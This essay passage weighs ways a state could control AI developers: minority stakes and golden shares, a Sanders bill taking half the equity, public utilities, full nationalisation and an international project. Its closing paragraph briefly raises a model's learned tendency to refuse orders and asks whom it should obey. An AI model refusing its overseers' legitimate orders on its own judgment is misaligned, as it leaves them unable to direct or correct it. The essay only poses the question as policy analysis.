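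A government's financial stake in a company can be separate from its control over it. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the US government paid $8.9 billion for almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel, with no seat on the board. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* explains that the government also has a "golden share" in US Steel, which carries no ordinary equity but lets it veto decisions such as plant closures. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto moving the developer's model weights abroad, even if taxpayers received none of the profit.

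OpenAI has discussed something closer to the Intel model. According to Ziady, its executives suggested that the leading American AI companies each put 5% of their shares into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion in July. If the fund paid out 5% of this each year, 340 million people would share about $2.1 billion, or roughly $6 each. For people to notice the payments, the fund would need many more companies or much higher valuations.

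Senator Bernie Sanders wants half. His bill would take 50% of the equity of large AI companies as a one-time tax, and would give the government votes and board seats. A company with $N$ shares that paid a fraction $s$ by issuing new ones would have to create

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,N$$

of them. That comes to about 5% more shares under OpenAI's idea and twice as many in total under Sanders's. With exactly half the votes, the government could block anything that needed a majority but could not pass it alone. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act bill summary* sets the threshold at $200 million in annual AI sales and requires companies with other businesses to split off the AI part. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* expects it to reach well beyond the industry's leaders. The Congressional Research Service has warned that owners might challenge the transfer as unconstitutional,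 according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The government must pay for property it takes but not for taxes it collects, so a court might have to decide which this was.

A shareholding also changes the government's incentives. A safety rule that cost a developer $10 billion in profit would cost a fund with half the shares $5 billion. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, asks who would get a Pentagon contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* warns that the state would also have a reason to rescue the company if it failed. Kalash proposes reducing these conflicts by putting the shares in a separate fund with few or no voting rights and ruling out automatic rescues.

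This looks like a good answer to Thierer's claim that small stakes and full ownership share the same danger, but only if later governments leave the arrangement alone, which they may not. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes a former Biden administration official who calls the government's stakes in the AI supply chain "an important point of leverage" for a president who wants to regulate the industry.

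### Utilities, nationalisation and an international project

The word "utility" can mean a private company whose prices the state controls, or a supplier that the state owns. Kim means the second in *Why we need a TVA for AI*. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to take over government factories and lease a dam on the Tennessee River. Congress refused, and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, which still sells electricity. Kim describes calls for a larger public role in computing, electricity and data, and in models for fusion research, codebreaking and defence. A public supplier would give the government and universities a system that no company could withhold, but it would not stop a private developer from building a more powerful one.

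In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for full nationalisation, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with. He objects to Anthropic's draft bill, which he reads as allowing a model to kill up to 50 people. That figure is only the threshold at which a judge could suspend a model, and people could still sue over fewer deaths. His stronger complaint is that secrecy prevents people outside the companies from knowing whether the developers are building something that could cause human extinction or merely inflating their share price. But the two possibilities call for different responses. If the fear is exaggerated, the government would pay an inflated price for the companies, and if it is justified, changing the owner would not be enough to make the system safe.

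Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be involved in an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared letting a start-up develop superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expected the companies to join more or less willingly and work with the government as defence contractors do, so the government could become involved without seizing any shares.

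A president probably couldn't order a seizure alone. When President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The price would also be high, since OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth about $1.8 trillion by mid-2026. The government would get the weights, the training records and the power to direct future training. It could not make the researchers stay, and without them it would have as much trouble correcting a model as anyone else who holds the weights.

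Nationalisation by one country also makes the problem worse for the others. In a related argument, Thompson says that if AI matters as much as nuclear weapons and China can't have it, China has a reason to destroy the Taiwanese factories that make the chips. By his fourth premise, a state that won't tolerate such power in a company is unlikely to welcome it in a rival state.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and the Americans wanted working inspections first. An international AGI project would face the same argument about who goes first. Its members would also have to agree on who gave the system its orders, and any of them could copy the weights and leave.

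### Which forms need AGI to be more than software

None of these forms of control legally requires anyone to deny that AGI is software. Export law has long covered software, and the American government owns shares in companies that make steel, magnets and chips. The reasons people give for each form better show whether they treat AGI as different from other software, because some of those reasons would also apply to a company that sells payroll programs.

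| Form of control | What the state gains | Whether the usual reasons reach ordinary software companies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Rules and inspections | Yes, if the product can do serious harm |
| Compulsory orders | Priority as a customer, or a block on some users | Yes, if defence or security depends on the product |
| Minority shareholding | Part of the profits, sometimes a veto | Yes |
| Public utility | Its own supply, or control of prices | Yes, if customers have little choice of supplier |
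| Full nationalisation | The weights, the computers and future training | Rarely, unless private control endangers the state or the public |
| International project | A share of control with other states | Rarely, unless states fear one another's possession of it |

Luckey's argument and Ball's defence of contracts both apply to anything the military buys, including maps and spreadsheets. Thompson's and Smith's arguments require AI to be extraordinarily powerful, but it could still be software. A program that could disable a country's power stations would worry a government just as much if a person had written every line.

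The Sanders bill also depends on a classification, but one that separates AI businesses from other businesses, most of which could be software businesses too. A company that sells a word processor with a built-in AI assistant would have to work out whether that product made it an AI business, with half its shares at stake.

Patel's question is the hardest to ask about ordinary software. A payroll program has no learned tendency to refuse orders, so nobody asks whom it should obey. The question makes sense for a system that can either follow or refuse a general instruction. It would remain after nationalisation, because an official would have to decide which of the state's orders its own model should refuse.
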